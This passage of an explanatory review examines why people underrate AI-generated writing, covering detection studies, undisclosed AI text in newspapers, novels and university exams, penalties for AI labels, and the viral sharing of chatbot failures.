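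Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in poetry when they reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery. In it, 230 people read five poems by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5, and rated each poem before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem's quality on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, and this held for both AI and human poems. But the AI poems were rated higher on average, so quality was a misleading guide to who had written them.

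Suppose that readers recognise half of the AI poems they rate in the middle of the scale, and that this share falls by 11.5 percentage points with each step up in rating. They would then recognise 27% of the AI poems they rate two steps above the middle and 73% of those they rate two steps below. If they recognised good and bad AI poems at those rates, and judged only by the ones they recognised, they would think that 46% of AI poems were good when 70% were.

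The cause of the link is unclear. People may take their own enjoyment as evidence of a human author, or suspecting that AI made something may spoil their enjoyment of it. Something else, such as a sense that the work is intentional, could also affect both judgements. Having participants rate the poems first doesn't settle this, because they knew the study was about authorship and could have begun guessing as they read. Whatever the cause, people like the AI works they recognise less than AI works in general, so their impression of AI is too low by their own standards.

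Application statements show a similar link. In *Comparison of Internal Medicine Residency Application Personal Statements Generated by GPT 4*, experienced faculty could reliably tell real applicants' statements from GPT-4's. On average, they rated the real statements 0.73 points higher than GPT-4's, but they rated the statements they believed were real 1.4 points higher than those they believed were AI-written. If their beliefs had depended only on who really wrote each statement, their mistakes would have made the second gap smaller than the first. Since it was nearly twice as large, they must also have suspected statements because they disliked them, or disliked them because they suspected them. However, the 20 highest-rated statements were all by real applicants, so the faculty weren't mistaking outstanding GPT-4 statements for human ones.

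All of these studies measure quality by the guesser's own opinion. In the news experiment, quality can instead be measured by whether the story was true, which doesn't depend on taste. Loth and colleagues' participants recognised 59% of the false AI stories but only 45% of the true ones, so they were 1.3 times as likely to recognise the worse kind. At that ratio, if 70% of AI output were good, only 64% of the AI output people recognised would be good. The models ranged from GPT-4o down to small open ones, and truth is only one part of what makes a news story good.

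Köbis and Mossink came closest to deliberately varying quality. In some of their tests a person chose the best AI texts, and in others the texts were chosen at random. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that this choice affected detection, and *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* adds that participants had particular difficulty with the hand-picked texts. Anyone who asks a chatbot for five drafts and sends the best one makes the same kind of selection. However, the experiments predate ChatGPT, and the worst outputs of models then were much easier to spot than a bad draft is today.

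Ease of reading also misleads people. In the Czech experiment with pairs of passages, Milička and colleagues asked participants which passage a person had written and which was easier to read. Participants tended to choose the same passage for both, although the AI passage was usually easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were almost eight times as high when participants found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, the odds were only about three times as high, so people can partly unlearn the habit.

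Milička and colleagues describe an experiment with the opposite result. Experienced teachers did slightly better than chance at telling good AI essays from good student essays, but couldn't tell poor ones apart. They may not have realised that a model can write a weak essay if asked. If the same happens in classrooms, teachers will notice more of the good AI essays than the bad ones and may overrate the work chatbots produce for their students.

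Whether a tell also makes writing seem worse depends on the reader. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' first set of passages, from before the fine-tuning, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, and they liked a passage less the more likely it was to be AI-made according to Pangram. Cliché density accounted for about a sixth of that effect. The 516 general readers, who saw the same kinds of passage, didn't mind the signs that Pangram detects and thought the AI passages were better written than the human ones. Most of them may not have seen a cliché as a fault or a sign of AI, as the trained writers did.

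This is weaker evidence than it looks about whether the trained writers would recognise bad AI passages more often than good ones. Pangram flagged nearly all the AI passages and none of the human ones, so its scores mostly separated AI from human writing and did little to distinguish better AI passages from worse ones. The readers rated the passages without having to guess who wrote them.

The signs readers use to recognise AI writing also go out of date. According to *StoryScope* (2026), GPT-5.4 uses far fewer of the em dashes that many readers treat as a sign of AI. The same study found that AI stories still differ from human ones in their narrative choices, even without the differences in surface style. Few readers look for differences in narrative choices. If developers remove the harmless habits readers know, readers may recognise AI mostly by mistakes and dull writing, and the texts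 they notice would be an even less representative sample of AI output.

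## Where unrecognised AI output goes, and how good it is

Readers who miss most AI writing will underrate it only if the texts they miss are better than the ones they notice. To find out whether they are, researchers have used detection software to search newspapers and novels for unlabelled AI text, and have secretly submitted AI answers to real exams to see what grades they got. The AI work that passes as human is good in some of these settings and poor in others.

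### In newspapers and novels

American newspapers publish a lot of AI text and rarely disclose it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found AI use disclosed in only 7. Some of the team work for Pangram's maker. But the detector flagged just 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new, so false alarms probably account for very little of the 9.1%.

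The audit didn't test whether readers noticed, but most people can barely tell AI text from human text, so they probably took most of these articles for a reporter's work. Readers probably also missed the AI text in the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, where Pangram flagged 4.5% of pieces, compared with 0.7% of the same papers' news articles. Some of the flagged opinion pieces carried the bylines of Nobel laureates, senators and chief executives. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text, so the AI's part could have been anything from a polished paragraph to most of the argument.

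The AI-generated articles were often inaccurate, though. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. Some of the gap could come from the newspapers rather than the models. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and only 1.7% at larger ones, and small papers may have fewer people to check facts. Even so, readers who took these articles for human work missed a lot of bad AI output as well as good, because an invented quotation looks just like a real one.

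Sales provide a broader measure for self-published fiction. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 romances, thrillers and other genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and sold on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. They ran the AI detector Pangram on each complete book and counted the AI text as substantial if Pangram flagged more than 25% of the passages. By that standard, 20% of the books had substantial AI text, 17% had a smaller amount and 63% had none.

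The books with substantial AI text made 12.1% of all sales in the launch period (pre-orders and roughly the first three months). On average, each sold about half as many copies as a book with no AI text. They did no better at the top of the market, where they made up 10% of the best-selling 5%, but that is still about 77 books. The most successful AI title earned $643,000 in a year from 80,431 sales.

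AI books' share of each quarter's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. This doesn't show that the books got better, because they also made up a growing share of new releases, and their share of sales would have risen even if each one sold no better than before. Their revenue per book got closer to that of books with no AI text, but mainly because books with no AI text earned less than before.

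Sales are an imperfect guide to quality because customers pay before they read the book, and its cover, price, advertising and author's following all affect what they choose. An AI novel may also sell because somebody rewrote it thoroughly. The sample has a survivorship problem too, since Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking. Ratings, by contrast, usually come from people who have tried the book. An earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, found lower ratings for books that a detector flagged as AI.

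The average AI novel is probably worse than the average human one, at least in this market. But a minority of the AI books sold very well without a label. Readers are more likely to hear about such a book when someone exposes it as AI-generated. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. If nobody investigates a successful AI novel, its readers continue to credit it to a human author.

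### In exams

Exam markers grade to a common standard and usually don't know whose work they are reading, so their grades are better evidence of quality than sales are. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues set up 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They used them to submit 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in five psychology modules. Real students, who took the exams at home, submitted 1,134 scripts for the same modules. The researchers gave GPT-4 a short standard prompt for each question and changed its answers only by trimming reference lists and lightly formatting the essays. The markers didn't know about the experiment.

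Markers flagged 4 of the 63 AI scripts for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only 2 of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 essays. Grades for the 59 unflagged scripts averaged just over half a degree class higher than the students' grades, or a little more than 5 marks out of 100. Only 16% of student scripts beat the typical AI script in the same module.

To see how consistent the advantage was, the researchers repeatedly picked a random group of students, equal in number to the AI scripts, and compared the median grades. In four modules, the AI scripts had the higher median almost every time. In the fifth, a final-year module, they had the higher median only 19% of the time, although that module had just three AI scripts.

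Scarfe and colleagues left the four flagged scripts out of their grade comparisons, so the results cover only the AI scripts that markers didn't flag. A lecturer at Reading who judged GPT-4 by the flagged scripts would have had only four to consider. The lecturer would have taken the other 59 for student work and thought better of the students because of them. Some of the real students may also have used AI, so the study doesn't cleanly compare human work with AI work.

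The department's guidance could also have produced the opposite bias, because it told markers to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true". A marker who followed that advice would have been more likely to suspect a good AI script than a mediocre one. Only four scripts were flagged, which is too few to tell which kind markers noticed more.

GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. ChatGPT also got good grades in a later test in mathematics, though they varied more between subjects. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, had ChatGPT answer all eight first-year exams at a British university in March 2025. They copied its answers by hand into 40 scripts and mixed these with the students' own. As far as the researchers knew,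 the markers weren't aware of the AI scripts when they started.

ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100 and the students 69.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In multivariable calculus, ChatGPT scored 86 and the students 64. It scored 54 to their 67 in the integration exam, largely because it relied on results that students don't usually meet until their third year. The researchers hadn't given it any course materials, and they regard its marks as a crude lower bound. They deliberately made the scripts hard to distinguish, so the experiment measured the quality of AI answers but not how often markers would normally recognise them.

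Not all AI answers are so hard to recognise. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) describes a similar test with typeset solutions to algorithm exercises. It reports that the models' solutions had distinctive patterns and formatting, which made them easy to tell from students' work. Copying the solutions out by hand would have hidden the formatting without changing the mathematics.

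*Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* describes a small test of whether assessors could recognise AI answers to medical school essay questions, and how good those answers were. The assessors named the right source for 53% of the answers they judged, but in only 9 of 20 judgements about answers from Microsoft's Copilot. On most questions, Copilot's answers scored as high as the students' or higher.

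Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026) found much more uneven results in *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health*. Markers graded 18 pieces of ChatGPT coursework mixed with 15 by past students, without knowing which was which. ChatGPT averaged 88% on objective quiz questions and 69% on reflective essays, but 42% on database programming and 7% on assigning the correct codes to medical cases. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and each average came from no more than four attempts. Even so, someone teaching medical coding at the time could have formed a low opinion of ChatGPT from a representative sample of its work, because it was bad at the task.

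### Why people get the credit

At Reading, the experimenters arranged for students to get the credit for GPT-4's answers. In ordinary work, people have to keep quiet about using a model to get the credit for its output, and many do. In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

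The share of people who said they had presented AI content as their own varies a lot between countries. It was 87% in KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) and 43% in KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025). These percentages count people, and someone who once pasted in a paragraph may count the same as someone who does it every day, so the survey doesn't measure what share of AI work circulates without a label.

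In a YouGov poll of 1,027 British undergraduates, one in seven said they had submitted work that AI had partly or entirely produced, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025). That is probably an undercount, since respondents had to admit to something that many universities treat as cheating.

People have reason to hide their use of AI, because others may judge them for it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to think less of them, and that others do. Observers judged AI users more harshly than people who had asked a colleague for help, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a Fuqua School of Business podcast with the researchers. *Disclosing AI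 use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed that they used AI were consistently trusted less.

Workers will do without useful help to avoid being seen relying on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), participants relied less on AI when the manager evaluating them could see how much they used it. Some of them later ranked other workers and were paid for correctly predicting who would do best in a second job. They sometimes preferred a worker who had relied less on AI, even when that worker's accuracy was ten percentage points lower. They presumably thought that AI users' results overstated their ability. That is a reasonable worry about the worker, but it gives the AI little credit for the results.

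The penalty isn't universal. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that it disappeared in Reif's experiments when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, and that frequent users were less inclined to think AI users lazy. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, with notes stating whether the author had used AI. The notes had no detectable effect on how competent the reviewers thought the author was. Almost 98% of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and they said they were very comfortable with others knowing it.

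Butler and colleagues didn't check whether every participant had noticed the AI label, so they might have missed a small penalty. But if the result holds, programmers and others who use AI openly should have the most complete record of AI work, because they would hear about each other's successes as well as failures. The record is less complete for tasks that reflect on the writer. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper about freelancers, cites research showing that people hide AI use more when the stakes are high or when the work is used to assess them personally, as in academic writing. People may also check those drafts most carefully before sending them.

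Some users don't think they are hiding anything, because they regard the work as their own. *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) is named after the mistake of treating work made with a model's help as evidence of one's unaided ability. For instance, someone might get a chatbot to write a working program and conclude that they can program, or send fluent emails in a language they can hardly read and feel that they have learned it.

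Kim and colleagues suggest several causes. The user writes the prompts and asks for changes, so it is hard to tell afterwards who contributed what. The result reads like skilled work, which people tend to take as a sign of skill in whoever produced it. The user also does less of the thinking and can't see how the model reached its answer, so they have little chance to discover what they don't understand. These causes are plausible, but the paper is a conceptual argument and includes no experiment measuring the effect.

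If people often credit themselves with AI output, even the person who typed the prompt may not count a success as the AI's. That would make them underrate the model only if they were quicker to blame it for failures than to credit it for successes. For example, they might say "I wrote a good report" after one session and "ChatGPT got it wrong" after another. Someone who takes equal responsibility for successes and failures overrates themselves but doesn't necessarily underrate the model.

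People can also discount a success when they know a machine achieved it. In this older pattern, called the AI effect, people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. The usual example is chess, which people thought for decades required intelligence to play well. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many attributed the win to brute calculation.

Language models have given people a new occasion to commit the toupee fallacy. In the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that when three AI systems were given suitable prompts, judges picked the real person no more often than by chance. They concluded that the systems could imitate people effectively in short conversations, and said the result raised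 questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

This doubt may be justified. Critics objected to the Turing test long before any machine passed it, and a brief chat leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. The AI effect is a mistake only when people change the standard solely because a machine met it. Unlike the toupee fallacy, it doesn't lead people to deny that a machine can do the task well. Nobody who saw Deep Blue win could think that computers were bad at chess, but a reader who doesn't recognise good AI writing may believe that there isn't any.

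### What detectors miss

An audit that relies on a detector will make AI look worse than it is if the detector tends to miss AI work that people have edited heavily, or the best AI work. Pangram, for example, tended to miss the fine-tuned imitations of famous authors.

Detectors may also do worse on ordinary web pages than on test collections. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram made no errors on a set of curated texts. The researchers also ran it on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated. It labelled only 58 of them (55%) as highly likely to be AI. The other 47 weren't necessarily misses, because these sites could also publish text that people wrote or revised.

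Those two results give a rough idea of how much a blind spot could change the newspaper findings. The most favourable assumption for AI is that none of the AI articles Pangram missed contained hallucinated claims. In that case, if Pangram recognised 97% of the AI articles, the share with hallucinations would fall only from 41% to 40%. If it recognised 55%, the share would fall to 23%, still more than four times the 5% found in human-labelled articles. Missed articles could therefore make the hallucination rate for AI articles look about twice as high as it is, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference from human-labelled articles.

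The book study is partly protected against missed AI text, because it counted a novel as free of AI text only if Pangram flagged none of its passages. Someone who rewrote most of an AI novel would probably leave a few recognisable passages, which would put the book in the group with a small amount of AI text. That group made up 17.1% of the books and 16.2% of launch sales, so its books sold nearly as well as the average book. They could be AI drafts that people improved or human novels with a little AI help, and the detector can't distinguish between the two.

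Translation is a more definite gap in AI detection. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, the translations got lower AI scores than the originals. Translation was far more likely to hide the use of AI than to make a human article look AI-written. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside what the detector is meant to detect. When AI translates a human reporter's article well, neither the reader nor the detector is likely to count the translation as AI work.

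Unrecognised AI output also includes short texts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) excludes samples shorter than 70 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) because Pangram, the AI detector it uses, needs longer ones. The paper says it measures detectable AI content rather than all use of AI. Most workplace messages and many product reviews would be too short for such an audit, although they are among the AI texts people see most often.

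A low count can therefore be hard to interpret. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), the detector Pangram found AI text in 105 of 32,516 reports, or about 0.3%, that financial analysts issued in 2023 and 2024. Analysts may have hardly used AI for drafting in those years, or they may have used it and then revised the drafts until the detector no longer recognised them. In the second case, the most carefully edited reports would be missing from the count.

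## What happens to a judgement once work is thought to be AI-made

Readers who dislike a piece of writing sometimes blame AI for it, even when a person wrote it. People also tend to think less of a work they liked once they learn that AI made it. Both habits make AI's record look worse than it is.

### Blaming AI for bad writing

Some Amazon customers now use "AI-generated" as a complaint. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. Dibia then judged 50 reviews without seeing the scores and agreed with the model on 49.

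By this measure, 38 of the reviews (4.4%) alleged AI authorship. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37) for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category, from gardening to American history. But all 13 allegations were about three self-published books, and nine were about one of them, so the 35.1% is a poor guide to books about generative AI in general.

Reviews that alleged AI authorship complained more about shallow content than other critical reviews did, with a Cohen's d of 0.90. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. By the usual rule of thumb, a value above 0.8 is large. If you picked one review of each kind at random, the one alleging AI authorship would complain more about shallowness roughly three times in four, counting ties as half. These reviews also complained more about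 poor writing and organisation (d = 0.78), and less about things like misleading titles and damaged deliveries (d = -0.66).

Reviewers may have blamed AI because it wrote the shallow books, or because shallow writing made them think of AI. The book's subject seems to matter. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, self-help or history. Someone who has just read a book about chatbots can easily think of AI as an explanation, but the books about AI may also have contained more AI text.

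Most of the reviewers had little evidence that AI wrote the book. On a closer reading, two of the 38 reviews didn't mention AI authorship at all. Of the other 36, seven simply asserted it, and 19 cited the book's prose style, shallow content or poor writing. Only seven pointed to signs of how the book was produced, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

Dibia therefore distinguishes allegations that several reviewers made independently and supported with concrete evidence from uses of "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic prose. One reviewer called a computer security guide "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language", which seems more a complaint about the writing than a judgement about who wrote it. Two others blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In contrast, eight books drew at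 least two allegations each, and reviewers of four of them cited signs of how the book was produced.

Even those four books may not have been written by AI, because Dibia didn't establish who wrote any of the 78. The study shows that some disappointed readers blame AI, but not how often they are wrong. It also looked for allegations only in critical reviews, so it can't show how often AI was suspected by readers who enjoyed a book, who would have had less reason to mention it.

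Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI. This clue is doubtful, since the expert freelancers who were good at recognising AI articles described AI text as usually free of mistakes. Dibia suggests that some of the books may have come from older or cheaper models with less polished output. But readers who treat every clumsy sentence as AI-written will mistake a lot of human writing for AI.

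People who judge pictures and poems also associate poor quality with AI. Chen and colleagues searched comments in which people explained their guesses about who made a work. When people used words such as "generic", "soulless" or "boring", they guessed AI 78% of the time for pictures and 93% of the time for poems. But such words appeared in only 3% of comments about pictures and 4% of those about poems. For pictures, people mentioned technical faults, such as badly drawn hands, much more often.

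A reader who calls a dull book "AI-generated" and means it literally raises a false alarm if a person wrote it. A reader who does this with every dull book will never find that people write dull books too. Using the label purely as an insult involves no mistake about AI.

### False accusations

People who write formulaically without using AI can face the same suspicion. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a university professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails. The professor thought being autistic might explain it, and said autistic people are commonly accused of this. An autistic student, falsely accused by her own professor, thought her formulaic style might resemble AI's. These are individual reports, so they can't show how much more likely autistic writers are to be accused.

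False accusations are also hard to correct. The professor knew who had written the emails, but a writer can seldom prove that they worked without AI. An accuser who doesn't believe the denial will keep counting the email as AI output, and may also feel they have caught the writer lying.

### What a label does on its own

People tend to dislike works they believe are AI-made, but that alone doesn't show whether the belief causes the dislike. To find out, researchers give everyone the same work and randomly vary how they label its origin. Any consistent difference in the ratings is then a label effect.

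Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. Their fuller research, which Dolan (2026) describes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, did find a penalty across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In most of the experiments, participants read a poem or story by ChatGPT, and the researchers told some that AI had written it and others that a person had.

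Labelling creative writing as AI-generated lowered its ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 with a human label would score about 4.7 with an AI label. The researchers tried to remove the penalty by using stories about aliens and robots, having people read articles about AI's impressive abilities, giving the AI a name and a gender, and presenting the text as a collaboration with a person. None of this worked reliably. People also penalised award-winning stories by human writers when they believed AI had played a part.

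Everyone in a comparison read the same text, so these experiments can't show whether AI writes well. Raj himself told Dolan that the study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all".

A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Readers saw the story credited to a human writer called J. Taylor, credited to Claude, or with no author given. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant.

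That doesn't rule out a small penalty. The AI-labelled stories scored about 4% lower than the human-labelled ones, close to the 6.2% average in the larger research, and Todasco and Cesare's final sample of 254 people was too small to detect an effect of that size. But the unlabelled stories scored lowest, which we wouldn't expect if readers simply disliked AI. One in seven participants couldn't correctly name the supposed author, even though the label had appeared just above the story. The researchers excluded those people, so a label may matter even less to ordinary readers who aren't paying much attention.

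There is more evidence on visual art. Dibia cites a 2020 experiment by Ragot, Martin and Cojean in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled as AI-made. In *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, De Rooij combined many such experiments, published between 2017 and 2024 according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*. On average, an AI label slightly worsened how people perceived the art and how much they liked it, and moderately reduced the meaning they found in it.

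*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted AI users less. According to Ober, trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors learned that a firm had used it in advertisements, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked it, didn't prevent the drop. People who thought AI was accurate still lost trust, but less of it.

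Labels don't affect every kind of judgement. People may enjoy a story less when they think AI wrote it, yet be just as willing to accept an argument they think AI wrote. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were almost equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

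*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted a host less when told that AI had written the profile, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. Most everyday reading now mixes human and AI writing, so this loss of trust may be common outside the laboratory.

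### When a good work turns out to be AI-made

Someone who believes that AI writes badly is most likely to change their mind if they enjoy something and then learn that AI wrote it. The label effect weakens that evidence as soon as they find out. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Popescu and colleagues in which people rated an image without knowing who had made it, then lowered their ratings when they learned that AI had made it.

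Porter and Machery's poetry experiment shows how much credit good AI work can lose when it is labelled as AI-made. People who had to guess who wrote each poem rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human poems 4.18. Two other groups read the same poems. One saw a poet's name on every poem, and the other saw a note saying that an AI program had written it. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.81 points compared with a poet's name.

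The AI poems had an advantage of 1.12 points when participants didn't know who wrote them. If the effect of the label simply adds to this, truthful labels would reduce that lead to about 0.3 points. Some of the 0.81-point label effect may reflect respect for famous names, since the human label always named a known poet. The result doesn't show that ChatGPT 3.5 was a better poet than Chaucer or T. S. Eliot, two of the poets in the experiment, because their work is harder to read and the participants weren't expert judges.

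Dibia cites a similar example from news articles. In a 2018 study by Graefe and colleagues, computer-written articles scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know the source, but readers gave more favourable ratings to articles they believed a person had written.

The label's effect on a reader's overall estimate depends on how many works are near the line between good and bad. If the reader counts anything above 5 out of 7 as good, a 6.2% penalty would push a story from 5.2 to 4.9, so it would no longer count. A story that deserved 6.5 would get 6.1 and still count as good. If knowing their origin makes one in five of the good texts seem not good enough, the reader who noticed 70 good AI texts and 240 bad ones would count 56 good and 254 bad. The estimated good share would fall from 23% to 18%, when the true share is 70%. Most of the error would still come from the good texts that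 the reader never recognised as AI-made.

People may judge good AI work more harshly because of how they learn that AI made it. People who use AI have reasons to hide it, so their use may come out only when somebody exposes them, as happened with the horror novel *Shy Girl*. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party damages trust even more than admitting to AI use. Readers of an exposed novel learn that AI can write a book they enjoyed, but they may better remember that someone misled them.

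A reader could like a story less after learning that AI wrote it and still conclude that AI writes better than they had thought. Most of these experiments measured opinions of the work or of the person who used AI, so they don't show how often people raise their estimate of AI's ability in this way.

### When a lower rating is reasonable

Some of the penalty may be fair. People value a hand-knitted jumper partly because somebody spent weeks on it, and they can value a poem for the same reason. They may also want a person's testimony. A hotel review is useful because the reviewer stayed at the hotel, so a chatbot's invented review is worthless as evidence however well it reads. Students may also reasonably want their essay to be read by a professor who is accountable for the grade.

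None of these people is mistaken about what a model can do. They could agree that the words of an AI poem are as good as those of a human one and still prefer the human poem. They are wrong only if they go on to say that AI can't write a good poem.

A label can also be fair evidence about quality when readers can't check the quality themselves. In the audit of American newspapers, AI-generated articles were much more likely than human ones to contain hallucinated claims. Readers with no time to check the facts would be right to trust an article less if they knew that AI had generated it. But this reasoning is only as good as the reader's estimate of how often AI gets things wrong. If that estimate comes from the failures they noticed, they will mark down the next AI article because of a biased estimate, then count the low mark as more evidence that AI does poor work.

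The trust experiments can't separate a reasonable preference from a mistake about quality, because they measured trust in the person. Todasco and Cesare come closer to doing so, because they asked about effort and quality separately. Participants estimated that a story took about 148 minutes to write if it had a human label, 75 minutes if it had no label and 6 minutes if it had an AI label. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long guesses.) Yet the label had no reliable effect on how good they thought the story was.

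Effort may still have mattered to some readers. Even among people who saw the AI label, those who thought the story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more. But they may have assumed it took longer because they enjoyed it.

De Rooij's results fit the idea that people feel the lack of a human mind behind the work, because the AI label reduced how meaningful they found it more than how much they liked it. One of the experiments described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) also fits this idea. Participants felt less awe at a painting labelled as AI-made than at one labelled as human-made, although AI had made both. The whole difference came from people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. Someone with that belief may call an AI painting uncreative by definition, without seeing any fault in it.

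An experiment by Raj, Berg and Seamans counts against the idea that the penalty is only a reasonable preference. They asked some of its 3,590 participants to judge a story as art and others to judge it on objective qualities such as coherence and logic. A story's coherence doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the second group should have had little reason to penalise AI. Dolan reports that they penalised it anyway, and no less than the first group did. Both groups rated the story's overall appeal, which leaves some room for personal taste. Even so, the result suggests that the label affected how some readers judged qualities they could see on the page.

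## How failures spread and how people generalise from them

Much of what people believe about AI comes from other people's experience of it. Someone hears about AI failing a stranger, takes the failure as typical of AI, and decides not to use it. After that, they are unlikely to see anything that would change their mind.

### Why errors get shared

In 2024 people shared screenshots of AI answers that recommended gluing cheese to a pizza or eating at least one small rock a day, or that counted two Rs in "strawberry". Sarkar (2025) argues in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* that hardly anyone who asked these questions wanted a correct answer, because they already knew it. They wanted an absurd reply to talk about.

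An absurd answer from a chatbot makes a good story at a party, wins followers online and brings clicks to news sites, while nobody gains much by reporting that a chatbot counted the Rs correctly. Sarkar's paper is an essay and doesn't measure how often people share right and wrong answers, but the difference in incentives is plausible.

Suppose 10,000 people try a notorious question and the model gets it right 95% of the time. If one in ten of those who get a wrong answer posts a screenshot, there will be 50 screenshots of failures and perhaps none of successes. Someone who sees them can't tell whether 10,000 people tried the question or 60. People also picked the question because models had already got it wrong, so even a full record of the 10,000 attempts would be weak evidence of how the model does at ordinary work.

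Gwern's *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* argues that ten stories of bad behaviour in a village of 100 people are evidence about the village, but among billions of people, almost anything that can happen will happen to somebody. The media can therefore fill up with accurate reports of extremely rare events. Similarly, if people asked chatbots a billion questions a day, and one answer in a million was absurd enough to share, there would be 1,000 such answers every day. If the models then became ten times as reliable, there would still be 100 a day, which is more than any newspaper would print, so press coverage could look much the same.

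Many AI failures are useful evidence, though Gwern thinks individual anecdotes can become almost worthless. People could reproduce the strawberry mistake for themselves, so it pointed to a systematic weakness rather than a freak event. (The usual explanation, which Sarkar mentions, is that models process text in chunks rather than individual letters.) One failure also proves that this kind of failure is possible, though not how often to expect it. Someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised may need to know that it's possible.

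### A count of invented citations

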